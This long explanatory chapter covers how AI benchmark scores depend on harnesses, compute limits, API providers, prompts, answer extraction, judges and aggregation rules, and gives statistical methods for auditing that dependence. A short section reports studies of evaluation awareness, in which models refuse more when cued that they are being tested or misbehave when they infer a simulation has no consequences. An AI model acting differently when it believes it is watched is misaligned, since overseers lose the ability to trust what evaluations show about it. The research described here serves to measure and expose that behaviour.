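A more capable model can vary more between harnesses than a less capable one. On *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while the less capable GLM-5.1 varied by less than one point across four harnesses. The amount of variation also depends on how success is measured. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score in Yao and colleagues' study, and that score varied little between harnesses, but the share of tasks it completed perfectly varied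 by 9 points.

A benchmark that is too easy can also make strong models' scores look insensitive to the harness. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 solved between 96.0% and 97.7% of the tasks across three harnesses, which leaves little room for a good harness to raise the score. A weaker model, Inkling, ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%.

For a capable model in a harness that suits it, the best guess is therefore a difference of a few points. That is still enough to change the order at the top of many leaderboards. A model's result in one harness also poorly predicts which other harnesses will suit it.

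### Computing resources

Even with the same model and harness, a score can depend on the computer used to run the benchmark. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system stopped any task that exceeded this amount even briefly, and its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, which used a more lenient system.

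Anthropic ran one Claude model at six resource levels, from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit. Raising the limit to about three times the recommendation reduced crashes from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score hardly changed because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6 points. The extra resources had made the test itself easier, because the agent could now use approaches that needed a lot of memory.

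Raising the memory limit helps agents that rely on heavy tools more than agents that use little memory. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of software packages and ran out of memory before writing any code. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed much less.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks, each attempted ten times. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. It has also noticed scores changing with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but hasn't measured this.

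Changing the computing resources and repairing faulty tasks can reverse the ranking of two harnesses. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes a revision that changed 28 of the 89 tasks, eight of them because valid solutions couldn't finish within the limits.

| Claude Opus 4.6 in | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 58.0% | 70.1% |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 63.8% |

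Claude Code scored 4.9 points below Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness, before the revision and 6.3 points above it afterward. Chance may have contributed to this reversal, since scores on this test are typically uncertain by 2 or 3 points, but anyone who chose a harness based on the earlier scores would have reason to reconsider.

Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's method for setting limits. In version 4.0, every task has an eight-hour limit, and the strongest models rarely or never run out of time. The project now also changes the first digit of the version number whenever a revision affects the tasks or the agent's resources, to signal that everyone must rerun the test.

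### API providers

Most testers reach a model through an *API*, a service that accepts requests over the internet and returns the model's replies. Developers of closed models usually run this service themselves or through a few partners. Many companies offer the same open-weight model, and some run it better than others.

Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs for each. Scores differed between providers for every model. Some providers rejected requests because of heavy traffic, and others returned empty or shortened replies. Amazon Bedrock, when reached through the intermediary OpenRouter, didn't receive the setting that controls how long GPT-OSS reasons, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. Newer models had more of these problems than established ones, which is a problem for testers who want to publish scores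 soon after a release.

In this experiment, Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. It normally makes sure that no such errors remain in its published results, so the differences between providers found here overstate the likely error in those results. A tester who skips that check could easily mistake a provider's fault for a weakness in the model.

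The request format can also affect scores. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own API format and the standard one that many testers use. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer format. A tester who uses the same request format for every model may therefore put some models at a disadvantage.

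### Self-reported and independent scores

Developers can choose favourable conditions, so the scores they report might exceed independent ones. Epoch AI checked this on GPQA-Diamond, using one leading model from each of eight developers.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
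| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

Epoch found no statistically significant differences. The largest, for Llama and Mistral, were one standard error each, in opposite directions. On average, the reported scores were only 0.7 points higher. Mistral's reported score comes from an outside tester whose result the company endorsed.

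This test would miss moderate exaggeration, because a difference has to reach about 4 to 6 points to be significant. That threshold is rather high because the standard error includes variation from the choice of questions, even though the developers and Epoch used the same ones. Six of the eight differences are below 2 points, which is better evidence against exaggeration than the lack of significance.

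GPQA-Diamond needs no tools or harness, so developers have fewer choices than in a test of agents. But independent testers can also get similar scores for agents when they use the same harness. *Delegent* (2026), a study of dividing work between models, found that Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code solved 68% of a sample of tasks from the coding test DeepSWE. Artificial Analysis had reported 68.4% for the same model and harness.

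### A common harness or each system's best

Using the same harness for every model prevents differences in software from affecting the comparison. It also stops a company from gaining an advantage by spending more on engineering. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model risks tuning the harness to the benchmark.

Running every model in the same harness can still favor some models over others. Anyone who ranked models in Goose alone would have seriously underestimated Qwen3.8-27B. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. A developer therefore has an advantage if the shared harness resembles the one used to train its models.

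Ramp's results, as micjm reports them, show how much the choice of harness can matter for current models. The generic harness in this test offers only a command line.

| Model | Own harness | Generic harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.4% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70.4% | 60.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.8% | 71.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 64.4% | 55.4% |

Terra leads Opus 5.5 by 2.6 points when each uses its own harness but trails by 10.6 points when both use the generic harness. A company that plans to use Terra in OpenAI's software would learn little from the generic-harness scores.

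Testing each system at its best is closer to normal use, but it is hard to ensure that people have searched equally thoroughly for each system's best harness. Epoch AI's Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard lists each model with its highest-scoring harness. A model that people have tried in seven harnesses therefore benefits from selection, as a company does when it tests many private variants. If the seven harnesses are equally good and chance varies their scores by 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 2 points too high, while the score of a model with a single entry will have no such bias.

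Yao and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing each model's harness on some tasks and scoring the model on others. They compared the results with those from one well-chosen harness shared by all ten models. On that benchmark, matching harnesses to models raised the share of perfectly completed tasks by about 2.6 points but changed the average score by no more than 0.14.

The most informative design is to test every model in every harness and publish the whole table, as *PolyWorkBench* does. Readers can then compare models within the same harness, or find the highest-scoring combination of model and harness if they are choosing a product. This design takes a lot of computing, though. Yao and colleagues needed more than 20,000 attempts to cover their models and harnesses once, with no reruns to measure how much scores vary between runs.

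## Prompts, answer extraction and scorers

In 2023, users of a public leaderboard for open AI models noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower there on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, than in Meta's own paper, even though the questions were the same. MMLU needs no tools or agent harness, but testers still have to word the prompt, extract the model's answer and score it. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face, the company that ran the leaderboard, traced the difference to the software that handled these steps. It compared three programs: the original code from Berkeley, Stanford's HELM version, and the one behind the leaderboard, from the research group EleutherAI.

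The prompts were nearly identical. HELM and EleutherAI's program put the word "Question:" before each question, for example, and EleutherAI's left out the line that names the subject. The programs differed more in how they extracted an answer. The original code took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rated most probable as the next token. HELM took the most probable token of all, so a model got no credit if that token was some other word, even if it ranked the right letter above the other three. EleutherAI's program compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both the letter and the text after it.

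Comparing complete answers also requires deciding whether to adjust for length. Suppose one answer has three tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and another has six, each with a probability of 0.6. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.125 for the short answer and 0.047 for the long one, so the short answer scores higher. If the program averages over the tokens instead, the long answer scores higher.

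| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Scores from the original code and HELM never differed by more than 2.4 points for the eight models tested. Comparing complete answers was therefore probably the main cause of the low LLaMA scores, although the prompts may have contributed. EleutherAI's program later changed to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning its leaderboard.

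In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through three widely used evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and by up to 22.7 on BBQ, a test of social bias. Li and colleagues call the comparison illustrative because the packages don't score the same thing. On TruthfulQA, for example, one package compares the probabilities of the answer texts, while another compares the probabilities of the answer letters.

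### Uniform shifts and interactions

A *uniform shift*, such as every model scoring 10 points lower, doesn't change the ranking on one leaderboard, but it misleads anyone who compares scores from two leaderboards. For example, a developer who tested a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B with EleutherAI's program would have thought it 15 points worse than the published model.

Switching from HELM to EleutherAI's program changed MMLU scores by different amounts for different models. LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by 6.6 points under HELM and trailed it by 3.9 under EleutherAI's program, a shift of 10.5 points. LLaMA-65B stayed ahead of LLaMA-30B because the two lost similar amounts. A ranking reverses only when the difference between two models' score changes is larger than the original gap between them, so models with close scores are the most likely to switch places.

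The cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues found an even clearer case on RedSage-Bench. Qwen3.6 led Gemma-4 by 40 points (85.9% to 45.7%) when a program extracted the answer from each model's written reply, but trailed it by 27 points (59.2% to 86.6%) when a program compared the probabilities of the answer choices instead.

Li and colleagues measured how often such reversals occur by testing three small models with up to 48 combinations of prompt template, sampling settings, number of worked examples and scoring method. On XSTest, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests, the combinations produced all six possible orderings. Five remained after the researchers removed the highest temperature and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. However, the 12 combinations that compared probabilities on TruthfulQA all gave the same order. The researchers counted any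 difference between two models as a ranking, however small, and each test had only about 300 questions, so some of the reversals may be between models that were practically tied.

### Re-scoring stored answers

In the MMLU comparison, the prompts and the answer-reading rules changed together, so we cannot separate their effects. Testers who have stored a model's answers can isolate the effect of the rules by *re-scoring*, or applying a different rule to the same answers. Any change in the score must come from the rule. A change made before the model answers, such as a new prompt, requires *re-generation*, or collecting new answers. The score difference then also includes run-to-run variation, so testers need repeated runs to distinguish that variation from the effect of the change.

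When several parts of the protocol change at once, scoring the same submissions doesn't show which change affected the results. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored the same manipulated product descriptions with two evaluation scripts and found an average gain in rank of 0.25 with one and 0.05 with the other, but did not separate the effects of the differences between the scripts.

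Berriche and colleagues used both methods on ten models and eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They found 15 types of failure, some in the questions and others at every later step up to the final average.

Two of their re-scored examples show how much a marking rule can matter. On RedSage-Bench, the model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its whole reply had to match the right answer exactly, and 80.0% when the reply only had to begin with it. On another benchmark, a program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, and the benchmark ignored unreadable answers, so Gemma-4 scored 100%. Counting all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%. Neither figure describes the model well, since it scored 70.9% once the researchers standardised the whole procedure.

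The largest failure at the stage where models produce answers came from a *stop sequence*, a string of characters that makes the software end a reply. RedSage-Bench used a line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its first line break came during the reasoning, so the software ended the reply before it reached an answer. The model's score rose by 85.9 points after Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, allowed longer replies and discarded the reasoning before looking for the answer.

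Another benchmark, SecEval, limited replies to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16. Every request failed, but the benchmark's software still searched the error messages for answer letters and by chance found enough to give GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

These failures are severe, but most models were unaffected. The table gives the largest and median effects of five failure types among affected models.

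| What varied or went wrong | Models affected, of 10 | Largest effect, in points | Median effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models misread a placeholder in the answer template | 4 | 90.9 | 81.3 |
| Rules for marking the names of attackers | 10 | 70 | 33.5 |
| Prompts with no examples, with examples, or with step-by-step reasoning | 10 | 40 | 7 |
| Comparing probabilities or reading written answers | 8 | 40.9 | 2.8 |
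| Rule for extracting the answer | 8 | 79.7 | 1.3 |

Changing the extraction rule typically moved a score by about a point, but it moved one model's score by 80. Such an interaction between model and extraction rule can badly distort that model's rank while the rest of the table looks normal. Testers should easily notice a score of 0.3%, but they are less likely to question Gemma-4's 45.7% on RedSage-Bench, which is plausible for a mediocre model.

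To see how much these choices affect rankings, Berriche and colleagues retested the models with the same settings on every benchmark, wherever the tasks allowed it. All of the ten models except GPT-5.4 moved at least three ranks on at least one benchmark, and Gemma-4 rose three to seven places on all eight. The old and new rankings were almost uncorrelated on one benchmark (0.03) and negatively correlated on another (−0.47). On the other six, the correlations were between 0.42 and 0.73. When the researchers resampled the questions, every shift of three ranks or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples, so the choice of questions doesn't explain these shifts. The retest changed many settings at once and required new answers, so it doesn't identify which setting moved which model.

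Berriche and colleagues found that none of the eight benchmarks set out to test formatting. Their scores are meant to support claims about knowledge of cybersecurity, and a misplaced line break is irrelevant to those claims. Deducting marks when a model ignores the required format would still be reasonable if a company planned to feed the answers straight into other software.

### The wording of the prompt

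In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested models with small prompt changes that should not change the right answer. They added typos, extra spaces, quotation marks and irrelevant personas, and had an LLM paraphrase the questions. In a checked sample of the altered prompts, 99.8% kept all the information needed to answer. The table shows the average drop in score across six multiple-choice tests for four of the eight models.

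| Model | Changes to words and spacing | Characters added around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the drop from the most harmful change in its group, so a typical change causes a smaller drop. Choosing the worst of several results also exaggerates the effect, just as choosing the best of several submissions exaggerates performance.

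A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, including those where only two neighbours swapped places. Putting quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt changed the ranking most, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompt contained no worked examples. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation lowered scores, but the rank correlation was still about 0.9, so those losses were closer to uniform across models.

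Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's marks comes from the prompt. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the share of prompt versions under which the model gets a particular question right. Then

variance of Y = (variance of p across questions) + (average of p(1 − p))

The variance of p is large when the model consistently gets some questions right and others wrong, while the average of p(1 − p) is large when changing the prompt often changes whether its answer to the same question is right. Suppose a model gets two questions right under every version of the prompt, a third under half of them and a fourth under none, so that p is 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. The variance of p is 0.172 and the average of p(1 − p) is 0.063, so the prompt accounts for 27% of the total.

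By this measure, prompt changes accounted for about half the variation in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These shares are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version once and any answer that would have changed on a rerun counts as an effect of the prompt. The shares also describe individual answers, which can change without affecting the score, as when a new prompt turns 20 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones.

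*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from strict ways of reading answers. The study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, some of which labelled the options with numbers instead of letters. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% depending on the template when its answers were read by the usual comparison of probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answers and an LLM judge compared them with the correct ones, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

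Rankings became steadier as well. The table gives the average correlation between the rankings of the same four open models under different templates.

| Benchmark | Comparing probabilities | LLM judge reading written answers |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The improvement doesn't require an LLM judge. For MATH, a test with free-form mathematical answers, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's, with a correlation of 0.96 for both. On GPQA-Diamond, the correlation was 0.50, so rankings can still change considerably with the template. In the multiple-choice comparison, the judge scored written answers while the strict method used only probabilities, so the two methods did not score the same outputs.

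Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. For the other 27%, correctness varied between templates, though the templates may not have caused the variation. The total scores hardly changed, evidently because gains and losses on individual questions cancelled out.

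The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Brittlebench, paraphrasing lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by no more than 1.2 points, which fits Hua and colleagues' claim that modern models handle rewording well. The large drops came mostly from typing errors and stray characters, which Hua and colleagues did not test. Brittlebench's prompts also included an instruction to reply with an answer letter, so some of the drops could come from answers that the software failed to read. A fair test of a model's knowledge should therefore extract answers leniently, so that unread answers are not mistaken for sensitivity to the prompt.

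### Scorers and rubrics

An LLM judge is itself a model that reads a prompt, so it can bring prompt sensitivity back into the score. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items. They gave each judge the same item under two instructions with the same meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated each instruction unchanged, because a judge may disagree with itself even when nothing has changed. The measure is

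cost of rewording = (agreement with itself on the same wording) − (agreement between the two wordings)

Claude Haiku rated a summary's coherence the same 99.8% of the time when the instruction was unchanged and 79.2% of the time when it was reworded.

| What the judge had to decide | Average cost of rewording, in points |
|---|---|
| How coherent a summary is, from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Whether a statement is true | 5.7 |
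| Which of two replies is better | 4.5 |
| Which of two passages is more relevant | 3.4 |

These averages leave out judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time on a task, because their agreement had little room to fall. Judges from the same company tend to behave alike, and after allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could be confident of a loss of more than 2 points only for coherence and truth. They also had no independent check that both instructions in each pair require exactly the same judgement.

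This result does not undermine the case for judges in Hua and colleagues' experiment, because deciding whether an answer matches a reference takes less interpretation than rating coherence, and two different judges gave nearly the same scores on ARC-Challenge. It is a bigger concern for open-ended tests that have no reference answer. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) also found that the effect of a judge's prompt format varied with the pairing of judge and tested model, and could reverse on hard questions.

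Changing the whole scorer has a larger effect than rewording its instructions. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five benchmarks that measure how often models comply with harmful requests, and paired each benchmark's prompts with all five scorers. Thirteen open models answered each prompt once, and every scorer marked the same answers. The table shows the share of answers that each scorer marked as unsafe on the prompts from one of the benchmarks, ForbiddenQuestions.

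| Scorer | Judge | What it looks for | Marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Any kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | A specific and convincing answer | 45% |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | An ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | At least 4 out of 5 for harmful compliance | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Llama 3 70B | Specific harmful details | 12% |

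Each scorer combines a judge, rubric, scale and threshold, so switching scorers can change several of these at once. The study doesn't measure their effects separately, but three of the scorers use the same judging model on the same answers, and their results still range from 29% to 45%. That 16-point difference must come from the rubric, scale or threshold.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell then compared the effect of changing the scorer with that of changing the prompts. When they kept the prompts and swapped scorers, the median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points. When they kept the scorer and swapped prompts, it was 9.9 points. Scorers mattered more for eight of the 13 models, and they call the comparison suggestive because the sample is small. The benchmarks also all drew their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, and swapping prompts might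 have had a larger effect if the prompt sets had less in common.

Much of the difference between scorers is in how harsh they are, which cannot change a ranking if it affects every model equally. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore also ranked the models under every combination, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it marked nearly everything as unsafe. Gemma-2 was always among the three safest models, and two models that developers had modified to stop refusing were always among the four least safe. The order changed most in the middle, where one model adapted for finance moved across nine positions and two others adapted for finance and medicine moved across six.

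The answers that scorers disagreed about suggest why some models' rankings depend on the scorer. A model may decline a request but explain the subject, or describe how data breaches expose private information without giving usable steps. A scorer that looks for any ethical concern may mark such answers as unsafe, while one that requires specific harmful details marks them as safe. Models that nearly always refuse or nearly always comply give few such answers, but a model that often explains while refusing can rank quite differently depending on the rubric.

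### Aggregation rules

Even when everyone agrees on the result of each task, the rule for combining results can decide the ranking. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, re-scored public results from benchmarks that ask agents to make existing software run faster. In one of these, SWE-fficiency, each task's ratio r is the agent's speed-up divided by that of a human expert, so an agent that equals the expert gets 1. The benchmark combines its 498 tasks with a *harmonic mean*, which gives the most weight to the lowest values:

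score = 498 / Σ (1 / max(rᵢ, 0.001))

A task on which the agent equals the expert adds 1 to the sum, and a task at the minimum of 0.001 adds 1,000. If an agent equals the expert on 497 tasks and fails completely on one, its score is 498/(497 + 1,000), or 0.33, whereas equaling the expert on every task would give 1. Beating the expert on the other tasks cannot make up for the failure, because even a very large speed-up only reduces a task's contribution from 1 to nearly 0.

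In the eight submissions that Chen and colleagues examined, the worst ten tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the total weight. A single task carried a third of the weight in the Claude Opus 4.5 submission. Chen and colleagues then rescored the same code with the minimum raised from 0.001 to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2 to the sum. Six of the eight submissions changed rank, and eight of the 28 head-to-head comparisons reversed. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first to third and GPT-5 from second to fifth, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose from third to first.

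They also tried the rule from another benchmark, GSO, which counts the tasks on which an agent matches or beats the expert. With each benchmark's official rule, the rankings of the eight submissions on the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.45. Applying GSO's rule to both raised it to 0.76, while applying SWE-fficiency's rule to both lowered it to 0.24. Part of the disagreement between the benchmarks therefore comes from the aggregation rule, and much of the rest presumably comes from the choice of tasks.

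Chen and colleagues do not claim that 0.5 is the right minimum. A heavy penalty suits a company that can't tolerate a single severe failure. But a company that tests every change and discards the bad ones loses little from a failed attempt, so for that company the official ranking gives far too much weight to a few tasks.

### Prompts that look like tests

Some models also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested four models in English and five Indian languages, with and without a cue that they were being tested for safety. Averaged over models and languages, the cue raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 3.9. Refusals also rose with a cue that never used the words "test" or "evaluation". A safety benchmark that models can recognise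 may therefore make them look safer than they are in ordinary use. Because the experiment supplied the cue, it doesn't show how often models would recognise an ordinary benchmark without one.

Recognising a test can also push scores the other way. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour, however. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined distinguish internally between evaluation and normal use, but *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that detecting a test and acting differently because of it can diverge substantially. Testers therefore have to measure behaviour with and without the signs of a test to find out whether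 recognition affects a benchmark's score.

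## How to detect dependence on the method

A benchmark's scores could depend on more than the submission in several ways. Each kind of dependence needs its own experiment, so a tester first has to decide which kind to look for. The table matches six suspicions with tests. The null hypothesis is what would be true if the suspicion were wrong, and the statistic is the quantity the tester compares with chance.

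| Suspicion | Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic | What a positive result cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark treats submitters differently | Enter identical submissions under different names | The name does not affect the scores | Difference in average score between names | Where the name had its effect, or whether anyone intended it |
| Labels of origin influence judges | Assign labels to the same texts at random | Each text scores alike under every label | Average difference between labels, and its spread across texts | Whether other labels or texts would behave the same way |
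| Scores depend on earlier rounds | Submit one text early and late in a sequence | The round does not affect the score | Late score minus early score | Whether tired raters, an updated judge or something else caused the change |
| Judges favour work like their own | Have every judge score work from every source | Judges differ only in harshness | Judge-by-source interaction | Whether a judge is biased or notices merits that others miss |
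| The marking rule changes the result | Re-score stored answers with another rule | Both rules give each model the same score | Share of answers gained minus share lost | Which rule is right |
| The ranking depends on the prompt or harness | Run every model under every protocol several times | A change of protocol shifts all models equally | Model-by-protocol interaction | Which part of the protocol matters, or which protocol is fairest |

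One pair of identical entries, like the pair Singh and colleagues put into Chatbot Arena, gives a single difference that may easily be noise. Detecting a small bias requires many pairs, with the names assigned at random.

The early-and-late test works better with a second submitter. Suppose B's text scores lower in round 20 than in round 1. If a newcomer who submits the same text on the same day also gets the lower score, the judge or panel has probably changed for everyone. If the newcomer gets the round 1 score, B's own history is the more likely cause.

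Submitting one text repeatedly can also reveal that an operator never replaces the panel. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and every call draws 50 new raters, the scores should have a standard deviation of 1/√50, or 0.14. Scores that vary much less suggest that the same people are rating the text each time.

Testers should compare the spread of scores as well as the averages, because Kang's condition covers the whole distribution. They should also choose their tests in advance. If they run six independent tests at the usual 5% level, a perfectly blind benchmark will fail at least one of them about a quarter of the time.

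### How many raters a test needs

Suppose the operator shows B's advertisement to 50 raters with the label "AI-generated" and to 50 others without it, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, half the figure used for this example earlier. The difference between the two groups' average ratings then has a standard error of √(1/50 + 1/50), or 0.2, and must reach 0.39 to be statistically significant. If the label lowers ratings by 0.1, about the size of Popov's average filename effects, the test will detect it only 8% of the time, compared with a false alarm rate of 5% if the label had no effect.

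The chance of detecting a real effect is the test's *power*, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For a shift of Δ and a standard deviation of σ, the number of raters needed in each group is

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% power. With σ = 1 and Δ = 0.1, this gives about 1,570 raters per group, or 3,140 in all. A shift of 0.2 needs only about 390 per group. If the standard deviation were 2, as in the earlier example, detecting a shift of 0.1 would take about 6,280 per group.

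Most operators can't recruit that many people for one advertisement, but they can spread the raters over many advertisements, as long as each appears equally often with and without the label. Differences in quality between the advertisements then cancel out, and the result doesn't depend on a single advertisement. An LLM judge can produce 3,140 marks cheaply, but they show only how that judge rates the advertisements.

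### What a non-significant result establishes

Suppose the 50-rater test finds that the label lowers the average by 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from a bonus of 0.34 to a penalty of 0.44. The effect is far from significant, but the operator cannot conclude that the benchmark is blind, because the data are compatible with a penalty large enough to reverse many rankings.

An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The tester first chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and takes as the null hypothesis that the true effect is at least that large in one direction or the other. Rejecting this hypothesis supports the claim that the effect is smaller than the margin. In practice, the tester checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. (The figure is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.)

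With 50 raters per group and an observed difference of 0.05, the interval runs from −0.28 to 0.38. This extends beyond the margin of 0.2, so the benchmark fails to show equivalence. It would fail even if the observed difference were zero, because the interval would still extend 0.33 to either side. With 1,570 raters per group and the same observed difference of 0.05, the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.11, and the operator can report that the label's effect on this text is smaller than 0.2. If the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of showing that it is smaller than 0.1 requires about 1,710 raters per group.

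The margin in an equivalence test, meaning the largest effect treated as negligible, should depend on how people will use the scores. If neighbouring entries on a leaderboard are typically 0.1 apart, a margin of 0.2 is too wide. The test can support the claim that a particular dependence is too small to matter, but no audit can prove that scores don't depend on the query method at all.

### Judges crossed with sources

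A tester can detect a judge's preference for its own style by comparing how several judges mark the same work. Suppose a judge from model A's family and a judge from model B's family each mark 30 texts by A and 30 by B.

| | A's texts | B's texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from A's family | 7.0 | 6.4 | +0.6 |
| Judge from B's family | 6.0 | 6.2 | −0.2 |

Comparing judges, as in Awuni and colleagues' study, cancels out the quality of the texts, and the second judge's harshness cancels out within its own row. The remaining difference, 0.6 − (−0.2) = 0.8, is the sum of the two judges' preferences for their own families. With only two judges, the tester cannot tell how much of the 0.8 comes from each.

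To find out whether 0.8 could be chance, testers usually fit a *mixed-effects model*:

mark = overall average + judge + source + judge × source + text + judge × text + error

The judge, source and judge-by-source terms are *fixed effects*, which the model estimates for these particular judges and sources. The text terms are *random effects*, which treat the 60 texts as a sample from all the texts that A and B might have written.

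The random effects keep the tester from overstating the evidence. The tester can subtract the second judge's mark from the first's for each text. These differences average 1.0 for A's 30 texts and 0.2 for B's 30, a gap of 0.8. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.9 within each group, the standard error of the gap is √(0.81/30 + 0.81/30), or 0.23, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If each judge marked every text ten times, treating all ten marks as independent evidence would make the standard error much too small.

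### Generalizability theory

*Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends this approach to every part of a protocol at once. Testers use it to estimate how well a score would carry over to other conditions they would have found equally acceptable, such as another wording of the instructions or another judge. Each kind of condition is called a *facet*. A *G-study* measures how much of the variation in scores comes from each facet and from their interactions. A *D-study* uses those figures to predict how precise a different design would be.

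The tester also has to choose what the scores should describe. In school testing, this is usually the pupil. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) analyses essays by 30 people, with writing tasks and raters as the facets. The variation in scores splits into seven parts: one each for people, tasks and raters, three for the pairwise interactions, and one for the three-way interaction together with everything left over.

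AI benchmark scores usually describe the tested systems. Shifts that change every system's score equally don't affect the ranking, so only shifts that differ between systems count as error in a comparison. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) calls this *relative error* and contrasts it with *absolute error*, which also includes the equal shifts.

The table gives invented variances for a benchmark with a 100-point scale, one prompt wording and one run of each item. The last three columns show each variance divided by the number of items or judges the design averages over. The last row gives the smallest statistically significant gap between two systems, 1.96 × √(2 × total).

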